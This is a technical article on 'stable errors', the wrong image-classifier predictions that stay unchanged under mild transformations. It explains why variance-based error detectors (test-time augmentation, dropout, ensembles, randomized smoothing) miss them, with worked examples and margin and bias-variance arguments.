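# Misclassified images that stay misclassified under random transformations

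## Stable errors and the methods that measure prediction variance

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Even good classifiers get some pictures wrong. A popular family of checks tries to find these errors by changing the picture slightly, running the classifier again and seeing whether the answer changes. The literature calls these changes transformations. Examples are a flip, a little blur or some faint noise, none of which should alter the picture's true class. If the answer changes, the picture goes to a person or a slower system. Otherwise, the answer is treated as reliable. Some wrong answers also stay the same, so these checks miss them. A stable error is a wrong prediction that keeps the same wrong class under a stated set of transformations.

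In this example with invented numbers, a classifier with three classes (cat, dog, horse) labels a photograph of a small dog with pointed ears "cat" with probability 0.96. It then classifies eight transformed copies of the photograph. Six of the transformations are the mild ones from the experiments in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026). The other two, a flip and a shift, are additions.

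| Copy | Predicted class | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | cat | 0.95 |
| Shift by two pixels | cat | 0.96 |
| Rotation by 2° | cat | 0.94 |
| Brightness × 1.1 | cat | 0.96 |
| Contrast × 1.1 | cat | 0.97 |
| Faint random noise | cat | 0.96 |
| Slight blur | cat | 0.95 |
| JPEG compression | cat | 0.95 |

Nothing in these eight rows would make anyone suspicious, and the animal is still a dog.

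### From raw scores to a decision

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit. Suppose the logits for the dog photograph are 6.0 for cat, 2.7 for dog and 0.5 for horse. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The three exponentials are about 403, 14.9 and 1.6, which add up to roughly 420. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.96 for cat, 0.035 for dog and 0.004 for horse. The classifier's confidence is the largest probability, 0.96. The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, here 6.0 − 2.7 = 3.3.

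A prediction with a confidence of 0.96 can have less than a 96% chance of being right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explained why in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The exponential function used to compute confidence grows so fast that it turns a modest lead in logits into near certainty. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes, their network averaged 80% confidence on the images it got wrong. But they also found that wrong predictions tend to get lower confidence than right ones, so confidence is still useful for ranking predictions.

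A ranking is enough to build a detector. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a classifier that gives every image a score, accepts the prediction if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The share of images accepted is the coverage, and the error rate among them is the selective risk. The score can be the confidence or the negative of the spread across repeated runs, so that steadier predictions score higher. The dog photograph easily clears a confidence threshold of 0.90 and also passes any sensible limit on spread.

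Geifman and El-Yaniv added a procedure that picks the threshold so that the selective risk stays below a chosen target with high probability. With a target of 1% on CIFAR-10, the detector accepted 78.6% of the images in a held-out half of the standard validation set, and 0.92% of the accepted predictions were wrong. That half held about 5,000 images, so the detector accepted about 36 wrong predictions. The guarantee covers the average over accepted images, so a user can't tell from it whether a particular accepted image is misclassified.

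### Three sources of random variation

Confidence comes from a single run. Variance-based detection needs several runs that differ at random, and there are three common ways to get them.

Test-time augmentation changes the image and keeps the network fixed, as in the table above. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, average the outputs and use the mean probability of the predicted class as an improved confidence. Variance-based detection measures how much the outputs vary. These two uses are easy to confuse because they start from the same runs, but they can differ considerably in value. On networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh found that averaging ranked errors better than plain confidence did, while scores based on disagreement ranked them worse. Averaging assumes that the mean output over the transformed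 copies is close to the output on the unchanged image. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) states this assumption as a formula, and its experiments on small medical images contradict it.

These methods depend on transformations that leave an image's correct class unchanged, and which transformations do that depends on the images. Mirroring is harmless for a photograph of a dog, but it often turns a digit into something that isn't a digit. When Bahat and Shakhnarovich took the confidence from the mirrored copy instead of the original, a 0-to-100 measure of error ranking fell from 68 to 39 on photographs of house numbers, but only from 85.8 to 85.3 on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in a hundred classes. Kalita and Singh had a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together, judge 360 transformed images and 60 untouched ones without seeing the original labels. It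 gave all 420 their original class, which is decent evidence that the transformations were mild.

Monte Carlo dropout varies the network rather than the image. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, also used it at prediction time, so that each repeated run uses a different random subset of the same trained network. The average of the runs is the prediction, and their sample variance contributes to the uncertainty estimate. Gal and Ghahramani argued that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over the many settings of the network's weights that fit the training data. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a simpler version that applies dropout only in the last fully connected layer and takes the variance of the top class's probability as the score.

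A deep ensemble varies the training as well. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five networks as a default. Each starts from different random weights and goes through the training images in a different order, and the ensemble averages their probabilities. All five see the whole training set, because giving each network its own random resample made results worse in their experiments. A fault in the data therefore reaches every member, which is a problem for error detection. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that stand in for engineering simulations, gives a general warning that members with highly correlated solutions produce narrow uncertainty estimates even if their shared prediction is inaccurate.

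A prediction can be stable under one source of variation and unstable under another, so calling it stable means little without naming the source. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which concerns labelling every pixel in an image, distinguishes dropout, which disturbs the weights, from transformation, which tests whether the output holds under changes that should not alter the answer. The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Using six transformations requires seven runs per image, counting the original, while a deep ensemble of five requires five rounds of training as well as five runs per image.

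### Measuring the spread

Suppose one has $K$ runs, and $p^{(k)}$ is the probability that run $k$ gives to the class originally predicted. The variance is the mean squared distance from their average $\bar p$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p^{(k)}-\bar p\right)^2$$

For the eight copies of the dog photograph, the average is 0.955 and the variance is 0.000075, a standard deviation of about 0.009. Label stability is a cruder measure, the fraction of transformations that leave the predicted class unchanged, which here is 8 out of 8, or 1. Kalita and Singh pair it with the mean absolute change in confidence, which they point out can miss a change of class. If the top class switches from cat at 0.96 to dog at 0.96, the measure is zero because the confidence hasn't changed.

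Divergence measures avoid this by comparing the whole list of probabilities. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output $p$ on the original and the output $q$ on the transformed copy:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The divergence is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the rotated copy gives 0.94, 0.055 and 0.005 for cat, dog and horse, its divergence from the original output is about 0.004. If the rotation instead changed the answer to dog, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.68 and 0.02, the divergence would be about 1.0. A detector sets a threshold between these values and rejects any image whose divergence exceeds it.

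None of these formulas includes the true class. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) proves that its measure of ensemble uncertainty is zero whenever all members give identical predictions, and the proof holds whether those predictions are right or wrong. Counting stable errors therefore requires labels. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) uses them to compute average wrong agreement, the share of pairwise comparisons in which two networks agree and are both wrong. In its worked example, five networks classify three images. The five networks form ten pairs, which gives 30 comparisons, and in 12 of them the pair agrees on a wrong class, so the average wrong agreement is 0.4. This measure can be computed on a labelled test set but not in deployment, where the true labels are unknown.

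Crossing right or wrong with stable or unstable gives four combinations:

| | Stable prediction | Unstable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted, as it should be | Rejected, so a person checks it for nothing |
| Wrong | Accepted: a stable error | Rejected, as it should be |

A variance-based detector handles stable correct predictions and unstable wrong ones well. It also flags unstable correct predictions, which wastes someone's time, but a looser threshold can fix this. No threshold can flag the misclassified dog photograph without also rejecting nearly every other image, because its predictions vary as little as those for an easy image that is classified correctly.

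### Where the intuition came from

Using transformations to catch a classifier's ordinary mistakes goes back to *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018). Bahat and Shakhnarovich chose five changes that could plausibly occur in real photography and don't alter what the picture shows: a horizontal flip, a horizontal blur, conversion to greyscale, more contrast, and a gamma correction, which shifts the mid-tones. Their opening illustration compares two photographs from STL-10, another ten-class benchmark, that the classifier labels with equal confidence. The predicted probabilities vary a lot between transformed copies of the misclassified photograph but hardly change for the correctly classified one.

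That paper claims only that a correct decision "may/should be invariant" to such changes, while an incorrect one "may be less stable". A year later, *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) reported observing that correctly classified images tend to get consistent outputs and misclassified ones tend not to. Its detector did much better on adversarial images, which someone has altered on purpose to fool the classifier, than on ordinary errors. Many networks already train on flipped copies, but the paper argues that a flip can still change their output because this training pushes each copy separately towards the correct class and doesn't force the outputs for two versions of one picture to match.

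The words "tend to" matter in these statements, and later users of the idea sometimes drop them. Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, 900 right and 100 wrong, and that 95% of the right ones but only 40% of the wrong ones are stable. (These figures are invented, and generous to the method.) A detector that accepts only stable predictions keeps 855 right ones and 40 wrong ones. The error rate among accepted predictions falls to about 4.5%, a useful improvement on the original 10%, but all 40 remaining mistakes are stable errors. Such errors should be expected in practice too, because a network may have learned to rely on a background that merely goes with a class in the training data (a spurious feature), and a flipped copy of the image contains the same background.

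### Scoring a detector

Studies in this area commonly use two measures of detector quality. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Work on attacks often compares clean and attacked images instead. The risk–coverage curve shows the error rate among accepted images as the detector accepts more of them, starting with the best-scored.

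Suppose a detector ranks ten predictions from steadiest to shakiest, seven of them right and three wrong, and the dog photograph comes third.

| Images accepted | Latest prediction accepted | Errors so far | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | wrong (the dog) | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | right | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | right | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | right | 1 | 17% |
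| 7 | right | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | wrong | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | right | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | wrong | 3 | 30% |

The AUROC is the fraction of the 21 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction in which the right one ranks higher. Two right predictions outrank the dog, six outrank the error in eighth place and seven outrank the error in last place, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71. If the dog were ranked last, it would be 20/21, or 0.95. The curve also shows that the error rate is zero only for the first two images, whereas a perfect ranking would keep it at zero for the first seven.

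The two measures can give very different results on stable errors. If 95 of 100 wrong predictions rank below every right prediction and the other five rank above every right one, the AUROC is 0.95, which looks excellent. Yet a user who accepts only the five steadiest predictions gets five mistakes. AUROC also depends on which errors a classifier happens to make, so Bahat and Shakhnarovich, following earlier work, do not compare it across classifiers. They rescale the area around the risk–coverage curve so that the worst possible ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. The ten-image ranking above scores about 0.78.

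In the original experiment, Bahat and Shakhnarovich tried to detect errors by thresholding the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a classifier's outputs on each image and on its mirror image. On STL-10, with a classifier that was right about 70% of the time, this method reached an AUROC of 0.809, which means that in roughly one in five pairs of a random correct prediction and a random wrong one, the wrong one changed less. Confidence alone, which doesn't require a second run, reached 0.807.

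## Why stability does not imply correctness: the mathematical arguments

Whether a transformation changes the predicted class depends on how far ahead the winning class was initially and how far the logits move. Neither quantity is defined using the true class, so a wrong prediction can stay unchanged for the same reasons as a right one.

### How far the logits have to move

Kalita and Singh prove an inequality relating the logit margin to the logit displacement. Let $z$ be the vector of logits on the unchanged image, $z'$ the vector of logits on the transformed copy, and $\Delta = z' - z$ the displacement. Let $a$ be the class predicted for the unchanged image, $b$ the class whose logit exceeds that of $a$ after the transformation, and $\gamma$ the logit margin on the unchanged image.

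Class $b$ started at least $\gamma$ behind $a$, because even the runner-up did. After the transformation it is level or ahead, so $z_b + \Delta_b \ge z_a + \Delta_a$. Rearranging gives

$$\Delta_b - \Delta_a \;\ge\; z_a - z_b \;\ge\; \gamma$$

So $b$ must gain on $a$ by at least the margin. The gain can't exceed $|\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|$, the sizes of the two changes added together. For any two numbers $u$ and $v$, $(u+v)^2 \le 2(u^2+v^2)$, because the right side minus the left is $(u-v)^2$. The two sizes therefore add up to at most $\sqrt{2}$ times $\sqrt{\Delta_a^2+\Delta_b^2}$. That root is in turn no larger than $\|\Delta\|$, the length of the whole displacement, which squares and adds the changes for every class before taking the root. A change of predicted class therefore requires

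$$\gamma \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

With a margin of 6, overturning the prediction requires a logit displacement of at least $6/\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.24. Lowering the winning logit by 3 and raising the runner-up by 3 gives a displacement of exactly this length, so the constant $\sqrt{2}$ cannot be made smaller.

The misclassified dog photograph had a margin of 3.3, so a logit displacement shorter than 2.33 cannot change the predicted class. Suppose the 2° rotation moves its logits from 6.0, 2.7 and 0.5 to 5.70, 2.86 and 0.46, which gives the probabilities of 0.94, 0.055 and 0.005 used earlier. This displacement is about 0.34 long, roughly a seventh of the minimum needed to change the class. The calculation doesn't use the true label, so every number in it would be the same if the photograph had shown a cat.

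For any classifier and any transformation, the inequality guarantees that a short enough displacement of the logits won't change the predicted class. A longer displacement can change the class but doesn't have to. For example, adding 10 to all three logits displaces them by 17.3 but doesn't change any of the probabilities.

The classical way to apply the result without running the transformed copies uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, a cap on how far the logits can move per unit of change in the input. If no transformation moves the image by more than $\varepsilon$, a margin $\gamma$ above $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$ guarantees that the class won't change. Kalita and Singh point out that the probabilistic version, which caps the chance of a change at $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, adds nothing to this guarantee. The cap exceeds 1 when the margin is below $2L\varepsilon$, and when the margin is above that,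 the chance is already zero by the deterministic guarantee. They replace the Lipschitz constant with a no-flip certificate that takes its threshold from measured displacements and also needs no labels.

Under the inequality, a wrong prediction can be stable because its margin is large or because its displacements are small. Large margins also affect detectors that measure the spread of probabilities.

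### Why confident outputs vary little

With two classes, the probability of the winning class depends only on the margin $m$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. If the margin varies across transformed copies with a small standard deviation $s$, the standard deviation of the probability is therefore about $p(1-p)s$. The table shows this for $s = 0.5$.

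| Logit margin | Probability of predicted class | Standard deviation of the probability | Probability if the margin falls by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 3.3 | 0.96 | 0.017 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.996 |

The logits move by the same amount in every row, but the standard deviation of the probability is about 95 times smaller in the last row than in the first, and the variance is about 9,000 times smaller. Variance-based detection on probabilities therefore adds little information beyond the confidence itself. It will rate a confident error as stable even if the transformations disturb the network considerably.

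The eight copies of the dog photograph illustrate this. Their probabilities for "cat" had a standard deviation of about 0.009, which corresponds to a spread of about 0.2 in the margin if all the other classes are treated as one. At a margin of 0.5, the same variation in the logits would have produced a standard deviation of nearly 0.05.

The standard deviation of the probability also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit doesn't change the predicted class on any copy, so label stability stays the same. But a margin of 6 with a spread of 0.5 becomes a margin of 12 with a spread of 1, and the standard deviation of the probability falls from about 0.001 to about 0.00001. A network trained to larger logits therefore looks steadier by this measure without being more reliable.

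*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) examines saturation as one input value grows without bound. It studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region its logits are a linear function of the input. As the one value grows, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the logits go to plus or minus infinity, and the softmax probabilities stop responding to the input.

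Ulmer and Cinà prove that four common scores then settle at fixed values: the confidence, the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes) and the mutual information (an estimate of the uncertainty that comes from the network's weights). The proof covers single networks, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. It requires every logit to depend on every input value in the final region. This condition fails along a decision boundary parallel to an input axis. In plots for a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, they found large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. The areas were less uniform for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

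The theorem concerns inputs far from the training data, whereas a 2° rotation stays close to the original photograph. It also doesn't imply that the fixed value is low, because two ensemble members could saturate on different classes and keep disagreeing. The mechanism still applies to ordinary photographs, since changes in the logits barely affect a saturated softmax wherever the margins are large.

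### The error that remains after averaging

Suppose a detector could measure the spread perfectly, with unlimited transformed copies. It would still see only part of the error. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the true class on copy $k$. A perfect classifier would give 1, so the squared error on that copy is $(1-p_k)^2$. With $\bar p$ for the average over $K$ copies, the shortfall $1-p_k$ is the sum of $1-\bar p$ and $\bar p - p_k$. Squaring and averaging produces a cross term, but the deviations from an average add up to zero, so the term vanishes and leaves

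$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_k)^2 \;=\; (1-\bar p)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures the systematic error for this image. A detector can't compute it without the true label. The second term is the variance. Three invented images show how one can be large while the other is small.

| Image | True-class probability on three copies | Squared bias | Variance |
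|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and wrong | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.00007 |
| Stable and right | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.0009 | 0.00007 |
| Unstable | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

For the stable error, the squared bias is about 14,000 times the variance. The correctly classified image has the same variance. Running three hundred copies instead of three would only make the estimate of 0.00007 more precise.

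Averaging the outputs doesn't help with the stable error either. Averaging removes the variance, so the squared error of the averaged prediction is just the squared bias. This lowers the squared error from 0.31 to 0.25 for the unstable image, but only from 0.94097 to 0.9409 for the stable error.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use a general form of this split to criticise methods for estimating uncertainty. Their randomness is in the training, not in the input: they imagine drawing the training set afresh many times and repeating the training with different initial weights and data orders. Their result therefore bears directly on deep ensembles and only by analogy on test-time augmentation. For any loss that rewards honest probabilities, such as squared error or the usual logarithmic loss, the average loss over all these trainings is

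$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{loss}] \;=\; \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{noise in the labels}} \;+\; \underbrace{D(p,\bar p)}_{\text{bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[D(\bar p,\hat p)]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $p$ is the true probabilities of the possible outcomes for an input, $\hat p$ is the prediction of one trained network, and $\bar p$ is the central prediction across all training runs. $D$ is a measure of distance determined by the loss function, which for logarithmic loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. $H(p)$ is the loss that remains even if the network predicts the true probabilities, because the outcome is partly random.

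Jiménez and colleagues split the bias further into approximation error and estimation bias. Approximation error arises when no model of the chosen type can represent the truth, as when a straight line has to fit a curve. Large neural networks can represent almost anything, so they expect this error to vanish for many of them. Estimation bias remains because a network learns from a finite dataset and is regularized, meaning that its training is constrained to keep it from memorizing noise. The finite data and the constraints shift the results of every training run in the same direction.

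Jiménez and colleagues use a regression problem as their running example, in which the network predicts a number instead of a class. The true curve is $\sin\big(1/(5(x+0.16)^3)\big)$, which oscillates rapidly for $x$ below 0.4 and is nearly flat further right. The noise is close to zero on the left and strong on the right. They trained a deep ensemble in which each network predicts both the value and the amount of noise around it. On the left, the networks missed the true curve but made similar errors, so their disagreement, which users of ensembles read as uncertainty about the model, was low where the model was wrong. The predicted noise there was far above the true noise, because the noise estimate included the networks' own systematic error.

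This last detail makes the example a weaker warning, because someone who added the predicted noise to the disagreement would still have seen a sign of trouble on the left, much like low confidence in a classifier. A stable error with a confidence of 0.96 gives no such sign. Jiménez and colleagues also chose a one-dimensional problem because it shows the effect clearly, although they report the same pattern on a real regression dataset.

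They claim that methods for estimating uncertainty about the model are "fundamentally incomplete" because they miss bias and each captures only part of the variance. They trained networks on 20 fresh datasets, with ten random starts per dataset, and found that an ordinary ensemble of ten, whose members all share one dataset, underestimated the total spread. They therefore advise treating uncertainty estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out labelled data or expert knowledge. One alternative in their survey, a second model that predicts the first one's loss, does account for bias, but it has to learn from errors on labelled examples.

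The claim about bias is mathematically hard to dispute, because the distance to the truth cannot be computed from the members' outputs alone. Disagreement among the members could still be useful in practice if networks with a large bias on an image usually also have a large variance there, since the variance would then be a proxy for the whole error. The decomposition neither implies nor rules out such a correlation.

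### Features that the transformations preserve

Small displacements are the other way for a wrong prediction to be stable, and the extreme case is a displacement of zero. Suppose the classifier's output depends on the image only through some feature $\varphi$, so that $f(x) = g(\varphi(x))$, and suppose a transformation $T$ leaves that feature unchanged. Then

$$f(T(x)) = g(\varphi(T(x))) = g(\varphi(x)) = f(x)$$

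If the output is identical on every transformed copy of an image, its variance is zero and its label stability is 1, whether or not $f(x)$ is correct.

A classifier that looks only at an image's average colour, and answers "ship" when the average is blue, would give the same answer after a horizontal flip, because flipping rearranges the pixels without changing their average. It would get most ships on open water right, but it would also call a seagull against a clear sky a ship, both before and after flipping. This stability doesn't depend on confidence. If the classifier gave "ship" a probability of only 0.55 for the seagull, it would give 0.55 for every flipped copy too, and a detector that measures the spread of probabilities across copies would rank the prediction among the most stable.

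Real networks combine many features, and most transformations disturb all of them slightly, so the argument holds approximately. If the features that drive the prediction barely change and the logits respond smoothly to them, the logits move only a short distance. By the flip inequality, the class cannot change while the margin exceeds $\sqrt{2}$ times that distance. The distance depends on both the feature and the transformation. Converting images to greyscale would break the average-colour classifier but would not affect one that relied on a texture visible in black and white.

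Some networks are insensitive to a transformation because their designers build the symmetry into the architecture, so the network doesn't have to learn it. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) calculate how much this harms performance when the symmetry doesn't suit the task. In their example, handwritten digits are rotated by 180 degrees. A 0 or an 8 stays the same digit, a 6 becomes a 9, and a 4 becomes a shape outside the dataset.

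An image's orbit is the set of all versions of it that the transformations can produce. A classifier that is perfectly insensitive to the transformations gives every image in an orbit the same label, so it makes the fewest errors when it picks the orbit's most probable label. It still misclassifies any image in the orbit whose true label is different. Wang and colleagues prove that the total probability of these errors over all orbits is a lower bound on the classifier's error rate, and that a sufficiently flexible network can attain this bound.

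They illustrate the bound with four images and one transformation, which swaps the first image with the second and the third with the fourth. The first two images belong to different classes and occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4. The other two share a class. A classifier whose outputs don't vary under the transformation must give the first two images the same label. Choosing the second image's class produces less error but misclassifies the first image, so the error rate is at least 0.3.

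This example uses a transformation that changes the true class, and the checks described in this literature are supposed to avoid such transformations. If every transformation preserves the true class, each orbit has only one correct label, the minorities disappear and the bound falls to zero. A completely insensitive classifier could then be perfectly accurate, but it could also give any orbit the wrong label. For example, a program that answers "cat" to every image is completely insensitive to the transformations, but it mislabels every image that doesn't show a cat. The theorem therefore proves that stability forces errors when the transformations change the true class in this way, and the preserved-feature argument shows that a stable classifier can still make errors when they don't.

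Two studies of adversarial images attribute networks' excessive insensitivity to the features they learn. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) reports that one can change the class-specific content of almost any input without changing the network's activations, because the network relies on only a few highly predictive features. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes that altered an image's class according to human labellers, while the models provably kept their old answer. They also prove that such classifiers can arise because standard datasets contain predictive features that are too robust, meaning that the features still indicate the old class after the content has changed.

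In these studies, altering an image changes its true class but not the network's prediction, whereas in an ordinary stable error the network misclassifies the original image. The suspected cause is the same in both cases. A network that is insensitive to most of the differences between cats and dogs will also be insensitive to most of the changes a mild transformation makes.

### A guarantee of a constant answer

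Randomized smoothing is a stability check that comes with a proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value in each copy, runs the base classifier on all the copies and returns the most frequent class.

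Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy comes out as the most frequent class and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every image within distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, and 99% of the noisy copies of the dog photograph are classified as "cat" and the other 1% as "dog". Then $R = 0.25 \times (2.33 + 2.33)$, or about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change ten pixels by 80 brightness levels out of 255, or a thousand pixels by 8. Since 1.0 is less than $R$, no change of that size can make the smoothed classifier's output differ from "cat".

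The proof for two classes finds the worst possible base classifier among those that answer $A$ on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. Shifting the image by $\delta$ shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. The share of $A$ drops fastest if the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to the shift, in which case the share becomes $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\right)$, where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations to a probability. This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With the numbers above, the limit is again 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond this limit.

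The proof defines class $A$ as the base classifier's most frequent answer under noise and never assumes that this answer is correct. If the base classifier answers "cat" for every possible image, $p_A$ is 1 and the certified radius is infinite, even for images of dogs. Making the smoothed classifier correct as well as stable is a separate task, which requires training the base classifier to recognise noisy images correctly. Cohen and colleagues do this by adding noise to the training images.

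Their main measure of success has separate requirements for correctness and stability. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certificate that reaches that radius. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, one of their classifiers had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. The difference of 18 percentage points consists of images it classified correctly but without a certificate reaching that radius. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many of them had certificates.

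In practice, the prediction procedure uses a finite number of noisy copies and abstains unless one class clearly leads the count. With the error probability set to 0.1%, there is at most one chance in a thousand that it returns a different class from the one that would lead with unlimited copies. Using 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues report 65% accuracy on ImageNet and abstention on 12% of images. If both percentages refer to the same test images and settings, the procedure returned a wrong class for about 23% of them. This is compatible with the 0.1% error probability, which covers only disagreement with the smoothed classifier, whose prediction may itself differ from the label. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes attacks that obtain large certificates for wrong labels, and it advises caution about treating certificates as a sign of correctness.

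### When stability adds nothing to the logits

The arguments so far show that a stable prediction can be wrong. Someone choosing a detector also wants to know whether running the transformations improves on the logits from the unchanged image, which are already available. Kalita and Singh give a condition under which it cannot.

Label stability and the change in confidence both follow from two ingredients, the clean logits $z$ (those from the unchanged image) and the displacements. Consider all images with the same clean logits. Some of them are right and some are wrong. If the transformations displace the right ones and the wrong ones alike, in the sense that the displacements have the same distribution in both groups, then learning how stable an image is reveals nothing about which group it belongs to. Writing $S$ for label stability and $C$ for the average change in confidence, the result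 is

$$P(\text{right} \mid z, S, C) = P(\text{right} \mid z)$$

The final step uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that ranking images by their probability of being classified correctly gives the best possible AUROC among all scores built from the same information. Stability doesn't change that probability, so no score that includes stability can beat the best score that uses only the clean logits.

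Suppose 100 images have identical logits and the classifier gets 90 of them right. If 80% of the right predictions and 80% of the wrong ones are stable, the stable group contains 72 right predictions and 8 wrong ones. Its error rate is 10%, the same as for all 100 images. If only 40% of the wrong predictions are stable, the group contains 72 right and 4 wrong, and the error rate falls to about 5%. But if all ten wrong predictions are stable, the error rate in the group rises to about 12%, so a user who relies on stability would accept a higher proportion of wrong predictions than if they ignored it.

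The condition compares images with equal logits, so it can hold even if right predictions are much more stable than wrong ones overall. Right predictions tend to have larger margins, and by the flip inequality, predictions with larger margins are harder to change. If stable predictions are usually right, stability may therefore be an indirect measure of the margin that takes more computation. This would explain why the images in early demonstrations looked persuasive even when the score built on them barely improved on confidence.

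Under this condition, stability cannot beat the true probability of being right given all the logits. Nobody knows this probability exactly, and the confidence only approximates it. A method that runs transformed copies can therefore still beat plain confidence if it compensates for some weakness in how the softmax summarises the logits. Kalita and Singh interpret the success of averaging as a better estimate of the probability that the clean logits already imply.

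They also expect the condition to fail when something corrupts the clean logits, such as input noise or an attack designed to raise confidence. An attacked image can have the same logits as an unattacked one and still respond very differently to a little blur. For ordinary photographs there is no such reason to expect a difference, though the mathematics doesn't rule one out. Kalita and Singh tested for one by holding the margin fixed and checking whether the displacement still separates right predictions from wrong ones.

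### What the theory leaves open

None of these results determines how common stable errors are. For example, two classifiers could each misclassify 100 of the same 1,000 images. The first classifier's errors might all have margins below 0.5, with the transformations shifting the logits enough to change each prediction, while the second's all have margins of 6 that hardly change. Both classifiers are consistent with every theorem above, but a variance-based detector would catch all of the first classifier's errors and none of the second's.

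Theory gives a reason to expect that some errors will survive any amount of training. Two photographs can be nearly identical even though one shows a cat and the other a dog from behind. A classifier has to give both the same label, so it gets at least one wrong, and if the label is stable, the error is too. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derive a limit from this kind of overlap between classes. They estimate that no classifier can label more than 67.49% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and provably keep those labels under all small changes. The best method had reached 62.84% in 2023. The third of images above the 67.49% limit includes some that a classifier gets right but would get wrong after some small change, so it is not a count of stable errors.

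Under extra assumptions about the data, stability can lead to correctness. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) studies classifiers trained on labels from another, imperfect classifier. It proves that training for consistent answers on neighbouring examples can make the new classifier highly accurate on the true labels if the data have a property called expansion. Roughly, this means that any part of a class has neighbours in the rest of the class. A patch of wrongly labelled images then borders correctly labelled images of the same class, and training for consistency across that border tends to correct the wrong labels.

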